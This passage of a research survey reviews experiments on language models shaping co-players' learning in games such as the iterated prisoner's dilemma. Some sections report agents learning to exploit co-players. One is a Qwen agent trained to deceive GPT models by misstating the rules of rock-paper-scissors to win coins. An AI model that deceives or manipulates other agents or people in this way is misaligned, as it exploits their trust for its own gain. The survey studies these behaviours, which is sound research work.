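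The shaper has more information than the naive learner, so its success might come from the counts alone. To test this, the researchers gave one of two naive learners the same kind of counts but cleared them after each episode. This made no difference in the IPD or Matching Pennies. In Chicken, the learner with the counts got its preferred outcome in four of five runs, averaging 2.60 to the other's 1.38.

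That advantage came from the letters used to name the actions. In 40% of the initial rounds with the original letters, the better-informed player happened to drive straight while the other swerved. When the researchers changed the other player's letters from S and G to N and M, the opposite outcome became common at the start, and the better-informed player lost every run, 1.00 to 3.00. A ShapeLLM agent that trained against a co-player with the new letters still earned 2.99.

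A summary of the conference version of *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* reports that shaping failed in the IPD when the researchers removed the memory of earlier episodes, whether or not they also removed the memory of the current one. This suggests that the shaper used its counts and that updating less often was not enough on its own. The summary also reports that shaping worked with Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model from Meta.

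The researchers also used the effect of letters to create different co-players. They tried all 325 pairs of capital letters and chose pairs that made the untrained model cooperate about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Shapers earned between 3.95 and 3.99 a round against all three co-players in the IPD and did similarly well in the other two competitive games. The range of co-players was narrower than the targets suggest. Averaged over its five prompts, the "50%" model in the IPD cooperated 66% of the time and the "25%" model 33%. Neither came close to defecting almost all the time, which would have given a shaper very little cooperation to reinforce.

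Changes to the prompt had a larger effect. When the payoffs appeared as a table, the shaper's average in the IPD fell to 3.50 and its co-player's rose to 0.53. With the actions in the opposite order and the bonus for unpredictable choices, the shaper earned 3.99. In Chicken, that version of the prompt lowered the shaper's average to 2.77, because in one of the five runs the shaper never tried driving straight and both players kept swerving. Playing games of 50 or 100 rounds after training had almost no effect.

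These checks show that the training method works under varied conditions. But the researchers trained a new shaper for each co-player and each prompt, so the checks do not show that one trained shaper can handle an unfamiliar learner. The researchers also adjusted the shaper's training settings in many of these cases. In the main IPD experiment, for example, PPO's clipping range was 0.0001 instead of the usual 0.2. A direct test of whether a shaper generalizes would pair a finished IPD shaper with a new learner. If the shaper kept defecting, the learner should learn to defect too.

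### Two shapers

Segura and colleagues always paired a shaper with a naive learner, so they report no results for two ShapeLLM agents playing together. They used no equivalent of the self-play schedule through which M-FOS agents learned to cooperate with each other.

If two finished IPD shapers met with their weights frozen, they would probably defect against each other, since both defected in nearly every round by the end of training. If they were instead trained together, the problem would be that both update only at the end of a trial, so neither would face an opponent whose weights change during it. They could still respond to each other through the counts in their prompts, which would make the experiment more like the one by Weis and colleagues, whose agents adapt during a game. It is unknown whether this would turn extortion into cooperation, as it did for some of the small networks.

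### How far the result reaches

Both models tested are very small by current standards, and Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be better at shaping or harder to shape. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) offers an indirect reason not to assume that size helps. In it, language models played a game between a seeker and a hider against an opponent that models another agent's learning. The 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-weight version did worse, with −13.0 and −16.1. The comparison is imperfect because prompts and computing budgets differed, and it measured how well the models played, not whether they could steer another model's training.

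Because each move was a single letter, the players also could not make promises, threaten, negotiate or reason in writing before they chose. Any of these could make a co-player easier to influence, or help it notice that the other player is exploiting it.

The least realistic part of the experiment is how the co-player learns. Its weights changed after every 100 rounds, all played against the shaper. Today's language models generally keep the same weights during a conversation. A developer may later train a model on records of its interactions, but one counterpart would normally supply only a small part of that data and so have much less influence. Segura and colleagues see the risk mainly for models that keep learning from their interactions after release. Such a model would come closest to the experiment's conditions if it dealt repeatedly with the same agent.

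No other group appears to have repeated the study. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced the nearest later method, Foresight Policy Optimization, which builds a model's influence on its counterpart into the training objective. The method improved strategic reasoning in models of several sizes trained by self-play on two word games, one cooperative and one competitive. It was designed to improve reasoning, and the paper did not test whether a model could steer the weight updates of a separate learner.

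## Advantage Alignment for language models

ShapeLLM agents learned to exploit their co-players whenever that earned them the most. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues instead wanted language models that cooperate with each other but still resist greedy players. They used Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had derived for small networks by assuming that co-players favour actions with high Q-values. The method reinforces actions that help the co-player if the game has gone well for the agent, and actions that harm the co-player if the game has gone badly.

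The paper first appeared in 2025, and its latest version dates from November 2026. Its main experiments involved fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model with seven billion weights, more than three times as many as the Gemma model used for ShapeLLM.

### Three games

Each game has two players and lasts ten rounds. The first is the IPD. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Language models' training data probably includes a lot of text about this game, so the prompt omits its name and labels the actions A and B.

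The second game, Split No-Comm, is a text version of the negotiation game from the original Advantage Alignment experiments. The players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players see all the values. At least one kind of item is worth more to one player than to the other, but the total value is the same for both. Each player states how many items of each kind it wants. As in the original game, both players get what they asked for if there are enough items, and otherwise they share the items in proportion to their requests.

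The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. The players divide only ten coins. Each player gets a different hand (rock, paper or scissors) and sees only its own. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players take turns sending one message each, then submit their requests at the same time. They see both hands and both requests before the next round.

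Suppose Alice has paper and Bob has scissors. Scissors beats paper, so each coin is worth 10 to Bob and only 1 to Alice.

| What happens | Coins (Alice, Bob) | Alice's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice asks for 0, Bob for 10 | 0, 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Both ask for 10 | 5, 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Alice claims to have rock, Bob believes her and asks for 0 | 10, 0 | 10 | 0 |

If Alice asks for coins she hardly values, she gains 5 points and Bob loses 50. If she also persuades him that she has the winning hand, she gains 10 and he loses 100.

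Over many rounds, each player has the winning hand about half the time. The rules of the two splitting games therefore lead to these average scores per round, where a defector always asks for everything and everyone tells the truth:

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 50 each |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Defector and cooperator | 141.7 and 68.3 | 52.5 and 25 |

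Trust-and-Split is a milder dilemma than the IPD. A player with the losing hand forgoes 5 points by giving up the coins. If the co-player does the same in the next round, the player gains 50 points when it has the winning hand, which averages to 25. With the game's discount factor of 0.96, giving up the coins is worthwhile if it raises the co-player's chance of reciprocating by more than 21 percentage points. In an IPD with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the threshold is 52 percentage points.

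### Ordinary training makes the models greedy

As a baseline, Piche and colleagues trained each model to maximise its own reward. They used a multi-agent version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models that compares each attempt at a task with other attempts at the same task. Each player treats the other as part of the environment, as a naive learner does. Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B all ended up with the scores of mutual defection in all three games.

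In the IPD, every model started above the mutual-defection score and fell to it during training. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than two defectors would and then fell back, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. The IPD therefore provides the strongest evidence that training removes an existing tendency to cooperate.

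In Split No-Comm, the trained models asked for everything, including items they valued less than their co-player did. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully and then asked for all ten coins. Lying would have gained them little, because two players who both ask for everything get five coins each, whatever hands they reported.

A model that starts out cooperative may be unable to sustain cooperation. If it cooperates 80% of the time regardless of what its co-player does, the co-player loses nothing by defecting. The co-player will then learn to defect in training, even in a mild dilemma like Trust-and-Split. Reciprocity would prevent this, but ordinary training doesn't credit an agent for how its reciprocity changes what the co-player learns.

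In Trust-and-Split, models trained on the sum of both players' rewards reached the highest possible score with each other, but models trained on their own reward easily exploited them.

### Estimating advantages without a critic

Advantage Alignment needs an estimate of each player's advantage in every round. Duque and colleagues estimated these advantages with critics, which are often unreliable in language-model training. GRPO avoids critics by sampling several continuations from the same point and comparing their rewards. Doing this in every round of a conversation between two players would take too many samples, because each continuation would branch again in the next round.

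Piche and colleagues instead play a group of $K$ complete games with the same random seed. The players get the same hands or item values in every game of the group, so only their own choices make the results differ. Let $G_t^{(k)}$ be a player's discounted reward from round $t$ to the end of game $k$. The estimated advantage is the difference between this reward and the average in the other games:

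$$A_t^{(k)}=G_t^{(k)}-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\ne k}G_t^{(m)}$$

Sharing the seed matters most in Trust-and-Split, where luck can have a larger effect than skill. If both players always ask for everything, a player earns 365 points with the winning hand in seven of the ten rounds, but 185 with it in three. If games with different hands were in the same group, much of the estimated advantage would come from luck.

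The rest of the calculation follows the original method. The agent's credit for each turn is its own advantage plus the alignment term, which is the product of the co-player's advantage, the discounted sum of the agent's past advantages and the weight $\beta$. Every word or word fragment the model wrote in that turn receives this credit, so training affects messages as well as requests.

The group method also helps test the climate-investment study's suggestion that a lagging critic encourages cooperation early in training. It has no critic, and its estimated advantages in each round add up to exactly zero across the group, so a lagging critic cannot explain why the language models cooperate.

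The group method has its own complication, because the sum of past advantages should record how the game has gone so far, but each advantage in it includes rewards up to the end of the game. Suppose the first round goes the same way in all four games of a group. From the second round on, one game leads to mutual cooperation and the other three to mutual defection, and each player earns 20 points more in the cooperative game. Both players' advantages are then 20 in the cooperative game and −6.7 in the others. The product of the two advantages is 400 in the cooperative game and 44 in each of the others, so the alignment term favours cooperation. If three games led to cooperation and one to defection, the product would be larger in the game that ended in defection. When the players' rewards rise and fall together, this part of the term reinforces whichever outcome is rarer.

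This may help explain a problem the researchers report at high values of $\beta$. The alignment term can outweigh the agent's own reward, and the agent can then increase that term by making its own advantages negative, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

### Self-play, earlier versions and adapters

Both players use the same weights and differ only in their prompts, which call one Alice and the other Bob. In half of the games, the current model plays against an earlier version of itself drawn from a buffer. This keeps the co-players varied and makes it less likely that two copies settle into defection together.

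The buffer takes little storage because training updates only a LoRA adapter, as in ShapeLLM. Each stored version is about 0.1% the size of the full model.

Advantage Alignment took about as long as ordinary training. On one 80 GB Nvidia H100, a run took about 6 hours in the IPD, 12 in Split No-Comm and 48 in Trust-and-Split.

### Results over eight runs

Piche and colleagues trained eight agents in each game, each from a different random seed. In the IPD, the agents learned to play tit-for-tat. They cooperated with copies of themselves and lost a little to a constant defector because they cooperated in the first round. A perfect tit-for-tat player would average 0.9 a round against a constant defector, while two defectors would get 1 each.

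The table shows the agents' average scores in self-play in the other two games, compared with the scores of two defectors and two cooperators.

| Game | Two defectors | Advantage Alignment | Two cooperators | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 109.8 | 127.5 | 61% |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 41.6 | 50 | 63% |

The paper describes the first result as about 86% of what full cooperation would earn. Two defectors already earn 65% of that amount, so the share of the possible gain over mutual defection better measures what the agents learned. By this measure, they did much better than the small networks in the original negotiation game, which achieved a quarter of the gain.

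The averages also combine successful and unsuccessful runs, since two of the eight runs in each game ended at the level of persistent defection. If the averages include those two, the other six must have averaged about 119 in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, more than 80% of the possible gain in each game.

Against greedy players, the agents scored slightly less than a defector would have. An agent that starts by cooperating can't avoid some loss. In Split No-Comm, a perfect tit-for-tat player would average 81.1 against a constant defector, 1.4 less than if it always defected.

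The agents mostly cooperated with players who always cooperated, and in the IPD and Split No-Comm their scores were close to that of full cooperation. A self-interested agent has no reason to cooperate with a player who never retaliates, but training in self-play probably gives it few chances to discover this.

In Trust-and-Split, the successful agents asked for nearly all the coins when they had the winning hand and almost none when they had the losing one. The researchers also exchanged messages with the trained agents and found that the agents could handle different ways of describing a hand. In one published game, Bob claimed all ten coins with the losing hand, and Alice did the same in the next round. After Bob gave up the coins in the following round, Alice cooperated again.

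It is less clear how readily the agents forgive in Split No-Comm. An earlier version of the paper compared their strategy to grim trigger, in which a single defection can lead to permanent defection. In the latest version's example, the agent defects for two rounds and then cooperates again. Grim trigger would be a serious weakness if players sometimes made mistakes or misunderstood each other.

### What the alignment term contributes

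To check whether varied co-players were enough for cooperation, Piche and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero but kept the buffer of earlier versions. All three runs ended in greedy play, so the buffer alone is not enough, at least under these conditions.

This seems to contradict Weis and colleagues, whose small sequence models learned to cooperate without an alignment term when they trained with varied co-players. But Weis and colleagues used random fixed policies, some of which strongly rewarded cooperation, whereas earlier versions of a model that is becoming greedy may include few reciprocators or none. Fine-tuning a language model against a pool like the one Weis and colleagues used would be a more direct test.

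The researchers also had to choose a weight for the alignment term. They tried 0.5, 1 and 2 and kept the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greedy play, which was 0.5 in the IPD, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. They therefore chose the weight to encourage cooperation, although cooperation also earns each agent the most in self-play.

The best value of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every payoff would double the agent's own advantage but quadruple the product of two advantages, so the alignment term would count twice as much relative to the agent's own reward. Piche and colleagues divided the rewards by 5 in the IPD and by 100 in the other games. Anyone applying the method to a new game would have to choose both this divisor and $\beta$.

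### Learning to exploit fixed models

The researchers also tested whether existing models could defend themselves against a trained opponent. They used ordinary GRPO to train a Qwen-2.5-7B agent to play Trust-and-Split against a model with fixed weights. They did this with two OpenAI models: GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, set to low reasoning effort, and GPT-5 nano, a small closed model.

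The agent learned to exploit both. Against GPT-5 nano, it did badly at first, began to pull ahead after about 150 training steps, and kept increasing its lead.

One of the agent's tricks was to misstate the rules of rock-paper-scissors. If it had scissors and its target had rock, for instance, it could claim that scissors beats rock and ask for all ten coins. A target that believed this and asked for none would get 0 points instead of 100. In a published example, GPT-OSS-120B accepted such a claim. It used its reasoning for arithmetic and did not consider that the other player might be deceiving it.

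The experiment combines two weaknesses in the targets, which failed to check a simple fact and failed to protect themselves in later rounds, even though the game revealed both hands and both requests each time. A target that reasoned for longer might notice the false claim immediately. The GPT-5 nano result comes from a single run, because the experiment cost about $300 in access fees.

When Piche and colleagues trained new agents against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, the new agents learned to cooperate. Cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat, and the new agents found no better strategy. The researchers used only the six of eight Advantage Alignment agents that had learned to cooperate. The result therefore shows that a successful agent can resist exploitation by an ordinary learner, but not that Advantage Alignment reliably produces such an agent.

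A learner with more time might still find a weakness in an Advantage Alignment agent. Each run against one took about 12 hours, compared with 56 for a run against GPT-OSS-120B or GPT-5 nano. Some of the difference may come from waiting for those two models to reply, so we can't tell from the times how much less training the learner received.

### Evidence from bargaining

A small model can also learn to bargain well by training against a fixed one. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-weight buyer against a fixed copy of the same model acting as the seller. The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which led to deadlocks, and then learned to persuade the seller. It eventually captured more of the available gains than models over ten times its size, and it also did well against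 stronger sellers that it had not faced in training. Liu and colleagues blocked any reply in which the seller went below its own cost, so the buyer could not profit from such mistakes. In Trust-and-Split, by contrast, the learner could profit when its target accepted a false statement.

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) used more recent models and found smaller effects. They trained four Gemma 4 sellers of different sizes against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested them on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. Scores ranged from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the seller's best possible contract. When all four sellers had the same learning rate, the improvement in score ranged from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest.

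Higher learning rates increased the gains, but one small seller trained at ten times the original rate improved mainly against GPT-5.6-Terra, which is from the same family as its training partners. A strategy learned against one model may therefore fail against another. Piche and colleagues' exploit could also be specific to its target. They could check this by testing the agent trained against GPT-5 nano against other models.

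Neither bargaining study involved a repeated social dilemma. Each negotiation ended with a single deal or none, so the other side could not retaliate in a later round. The studies show that training can make a model a tougher negotiator, but they don't show whether newer models would protect themselves in Trust-and-Split. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano both date from 2025, and the current leading models are far more capable.

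### How dependable is the method?

A method that fails in two of eight runs is usable if developers can discard the failures, which are easy to recognise by their scores. But eight runs give only a rough idea of the failure rate. If each run succeeds or fails independently, six successes in eight are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 97%.

The researchers link the poor runs to a mismatch between the software that generated the games and the software that trained the model. The two came to assign different probabilities to the same text, which made the updates less accurate. The models' language then deteriorated, and they often failed to follow the required format. They had to retry their answers, so these runs completed fewer updates in the same time. The researchers write that the mismatch developed "eventually", so it could be partly a result of bad training rather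 than its original cause.

The evidence for cooperation comes mainly from Qwen-2.5-7B, whereas the evidence that ordinary training produces greedy play covers several model families.

The tit-for-tat result in the IPD also does not settle the doubts about the original small-network experiment, which Lee and colleagues failed to reproduce in any of six runs. A language model starts training with some knowledge of how people reciprocate, so it probably tries reciprocal strategies much sooner than a network with random weights.

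Training requires the co-player's rewards in every game of a group and many replays of the same hands or item values. Both are easy to get when two copies of the agent play each other in simulation. An independent company's agent would not have to disclose its rewards, and it could not restart from the same point with no memory of earlier games. Once trained, the agent needs neither the co-player's rewards nor the replays, so a developer could train it in simulation and then deploy it among unfamiliar agents. Its success would then depend on how closely those agents resembled the copies it trained with.

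The language experiments also involved only two players. Duque and colleagues had applied the formula to larger groups of small networks by adding up the co-players' advantages, and Piche and colleagues name larger groups as a goal for future work. Because open models struggle with long negotiations over several items, Piche and colleagues had already simplified Trust-and-Split to one kind of item and one message per player per round. With more players, each model would have to read more messages and work out which player had lied or taken too much.

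## Do ordinary language models infer and adapt to their co-players?

Weis and colleagues found that small networks learned to cooperate once they had to adapt to varied co-players within a game. They suggest that language models, which already learn in context, could come to cooperate in the same way. That inference depends on four premises:

1. A language model can work out a co-player's strategy from its moves.
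2. It then chooses the reply that earns it the most against that strategy.
3. This makes it open to steering, and training rewards other models for steering it.
4. Models that steer each other learn to cooperate if they train with suitably varied co-players.

Most of the evidence comes from models that had no training in shaping, and it bears mainly on the first two premises.

### Three reasons to cooperate

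A language model may cooperate because its training made it agreeable in general. It may also recognise the prisoner's dilemma and play tit-for-tat, which its training data describes many times. Or it may have inferred from the moves that this particular co-player rewards cooperation. Only the last case is an in-context best response, but two copies of the model would cooperate steadily with each other in all three.

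Testing against other co-players would distinguish the three kinds of model. The table shows what each kind would do in a long IPD with no announced end. The extortioner cooperates 80% of the time after its co-player cooperates and never after its co-player defects.

| Co-player | Habit | Tit-for-tat | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Always defects | Cooperates | Defects after the first round | Defects |
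| Extortioner | Cooperates | Ends in mutual defection | Cooperates |

A model that never defects gets no evidence that a constant cooperator would keep cooperating after a defection. A fair test would therefore start from a recorded history in which the co-player has already responded to both cooperation and defection. Unfamiliar payoffs and neutral action names would make it harder for the model to rely on a remembered strategy.

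*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, matched GPT-4 with a player that defects once and then always cooperates. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after the other player's single defection. This could be retaliation or adaptation to the co-player, since permanent defection is also the best reply to a player that never retaliates. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models behave very differently from one another.

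*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) came closer to the test described above by switching the co-player from one classic strategy to another mid-game. The models detected the switch and adapted, but the paper contradicts itself on whether they did so faster or slower than people.

### Reciprocity and the last round

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The table shows how often three of these models cooperated in the cooperation games, depending on the co-player's previous move.

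| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 resemble tit-for-tat, while GPT-5 Nano defects almost regardless of what its co-player does. The prompt stated that there would be ten rounds, so defecting in the tenth is the best reply to any co-player. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. It could work out that it should defect in the last round from the rules alone, without inferring anything about its co-player. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not reason backwards from the end.

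Affonso mainly compares the models by overall cooperation rate, which ranges from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the nine frontier models played only against scripted strategies, once per pairing, while the other 16 also played against each other. A reciprocating model's overall rate depends on its opponents, so the rates in the table are more informative.

Another way to look for habit is to vary how many past rounds a model can see. In one of the four social dilemmas in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Gemma-3-12B cooperated about 100% of the time whether it saw none of the earlier rounds or 80 of them, which looks like habit. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one round and 25% when it saw 80, so the history affected its behaviour, but this doesn't show that it was finding better replies.

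### CoopEval: cooperation with and without repetition

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested which rules lead language models to cooperate. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was prompted to maximise its own points and played with every combination of co-players in the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return.

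The researchers first ran each game as a single round, then added one of four mechanisms. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, each player met new co-players every round and saw their records. With mediation, players could let a third party with a published plan move for them. With contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each player did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

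This table converts the average payoffs to a scale on which 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates.

| Game | Single round | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% | 41% | 83% | 84% |
| Public goods | 3% | 33% | 17% | 47% | 88% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 6% | 36% | 4% | 67% | 71% |
| Trust game | 9% | 89% | 67% | 81% | 78% |
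| Average | 7% | 59% | 32% | 69% | 80% |

In the single-round games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, so recent models told to maximise their points do not cooperate unconditionally. They cooperated much more when told the game would repeat, which shows that they respond to the description of the game. It is less clear whether they respond to the particular co-player, because a game with an 80% chance of continuing after each round lasts five rounds on average, which leaves little time to infer a strategy.

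The reputation results are evidence against careful inference. Models cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the previous round than with players who had no record yet. Additional information about whom their co-players had met before lowered average cooperation from 32% to 23%.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma from 70% to 90% and found that repetition worked about equally well throughout. The models may still have considered the odds. With these payoffs, cooperating with a player who punishes defection permanently is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is above 50%, so a best responder would not have changed its play either. A test at 30% would better show whether the models respond to the odds.

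In a further simulation, models that earned more became more common in the population. The average payoff rose to 99% of the full-cooperation level in repeated games but fell to 2% in single-round games. Only the mix of models changed, and no model learned anything. The simulation shows that reciprocating models can do well among others like them, but not that training would make a model reciprocate.

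### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tests more directly whether models adjust to incentives and partners. In its game, six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the total reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability $p$.

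If each player contributes the fair share of 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep $40(1-p)$. The group therefore does best to contribute nothing when $p$ is below 1/2, and just enough to reach the target when $p$ is above 1/2.

When copies of the same model played together, four of the five models tested contributed close to the fair share at every risk level above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, contributed far more. All but GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero, although doing so could not benefit anyone.

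The researchers then had each model play with five scripted partners, without telling it that they were scripted. When the partners always gave nothing, the group could not reach the target, and when they always gave 4, the partners reached it without the model's help, so the best reply in both cases was to contribute nothing. The table shows the average total contribution and, in brackets, the part made after the outcome was already certain.

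| Model | With copies of itself | Partners give nothing | Partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 (0.1) | 15.3 (1.1) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.8 (0.2) | 10.9 (0.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 (0.0) | 4.5 (0.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 29.9 (12.1) | 20.4 (8.1) |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 30.7 (11.1) | 32.9 (16.2) |

The paper's title is too strong for the first three models. They contributed less with both kinds of partner and almost stopped once the result was certain. Some early contributions are also reasonable while a player is still learning how its partners behave. However, the models' contributions barely changed with risk. With partners who contributed the fair share, the best reply jumps from 0 to 20 units as $p$ passes 1/2, but no model's contribution differed by more than 2 units between low and high risk. The models played optimally in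 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the fair share happened to be the best reply.

Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, in separate calls, which strategy would earn more. The Claude, Gemini and GPT models usually answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but they did not adjust their contributions to it.

The prompt explains some of the difference from CoopEval. In the main version, the researchers never stated the player's goal and wrote that the group "must" reach the target. With neutral wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 still contributed 18.0 units at zero risk. When they added that only its own final payoff mattered, this fell to 0.3, so an instruction can override the habit when there is no risk. At a risk of 10%, however, the model still contributed 19.8 units, which would make sense only for a very risk-averse player.

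The five models are ones a company might run in large numbers, not their developers' strongest. They had to add up the pool themselves, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the late contributions.

### Knowing the co-player and acting on it

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played two-action games with random payoffs, so the models could not rely on a remembered strategy. Each opponent chose its actions with fixed probabilities. To study inference separately from action, the researchers trained simple linear models, called probes, to estimate those probabilities from the language model's internal activity.

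The probes' estimates were more accurate than what the models stated when asked. In about 95% of games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama closed only 34% of the gap between random and optimal play. The models had the information needed for a good reply but often failed to use it. Their estimates also became less reliable over time. By round ten, their internal updates matched Bayes' rule less than half as well as they had at the start.

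These models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, and their opponents never adapted. *Beyond Successful Play* tested GPT-5.4, with reasoning, on a harder problem. In its hide-and-seek game, which works like Matching Pennies, some opponents estimated how the model would play and updated those estimates every round.

GPT-5.4 picked the better action in 66.7% of 54 test decisions when it was given only the history, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 96.3% when the researchers told it what the opponent currently expected it to do. GPT-5.4 could therefore act on a correct belief but had trouble forming one, which is the opposite of the weakness Sobotka and colleagues found. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in models, opponents and the use of reasoning. A model needs to both form a correct belief and act on it to play a best response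 in context.

Training can improve the first of them. The same study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to predict opponents' actions. Leaving out the description of the opponent in half of the training examples forced the model to rely on the history and reduced its error by 32%. Its predictions improved for two of the three kinds of opponent but got worse for the simplest.

There is also a theoretical argument that reasoning models will eventually infer and adapt to their co-players' strategies. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents play best responses in the long run if they sample a guess about the co-player's strategy, update it by Bayes' rule and plan accordingly. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium. But permanent defection is also a Nash equilibrium in the IPD, so the theorem does not predict cooperation there.

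### Steering, and the experiment nobody has reported

Reinforcement learning can teach a language model to exploit another whose weights are fixed, as the Trust-and-Split experiments showed. There is less evidence that models without such training influence a co-player that adapts. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), a language model setting prices could earn more than Exp3, a standard algorithm that learns which choices pay best. It could also exploit simple rules such as always undercutting the last price. But an agent can earn more than a learning algorithm by adapting faster, without influencing what the algorithm learns. Cooperation between sellers can also mean high prices for buyers.

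Models that reciprocate may encourage cooperation without inferring anything about their co-players. Claude Opus 4.6 was 88 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, well above the 52 points needed to make cooperation worthwhile in the usual IPD. If this difference held in that game, a selfish learner facing this model would learn to cooperate, as it would against tit-for-tat. This route to cooperation differs from mutual extortion because it depends on a fixed disposition instead of a readiness to yield. That disposition may be fragile, since ordinary reinforcement learning made several initially cooperative models greedy.

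No published experiment appears to have trained language models in a mixed pool like the one Weis and colleagues used. The closest is *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), in which models learned to play the hidden-role game Avalon against other language models with fixed weights. They became particularly good at working out roles and predicting other players' decisions. This supports the idea that training against other agents improves inference, but Avalon is not a social dilemma.

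A direct test would fine-tune two language models, each on its own rewards, with half of each model's games against the other model and half against random fixed policies. The models must be unable to tell which kind of co-player they face, because the small networks defected when they knew. A script that sends only moves is easy to tell from a language model that writes messages, so every player would be limited to single-letter moves. Researchers could then repeat the training with labelled co-players and test both versions against the constant cooperator and the extortioner in the first table. The result would closely match the one in small networks if only the models trained without labels cooperated with each other, and if those models also gave the best reply to both the cooperator and the extortioner.
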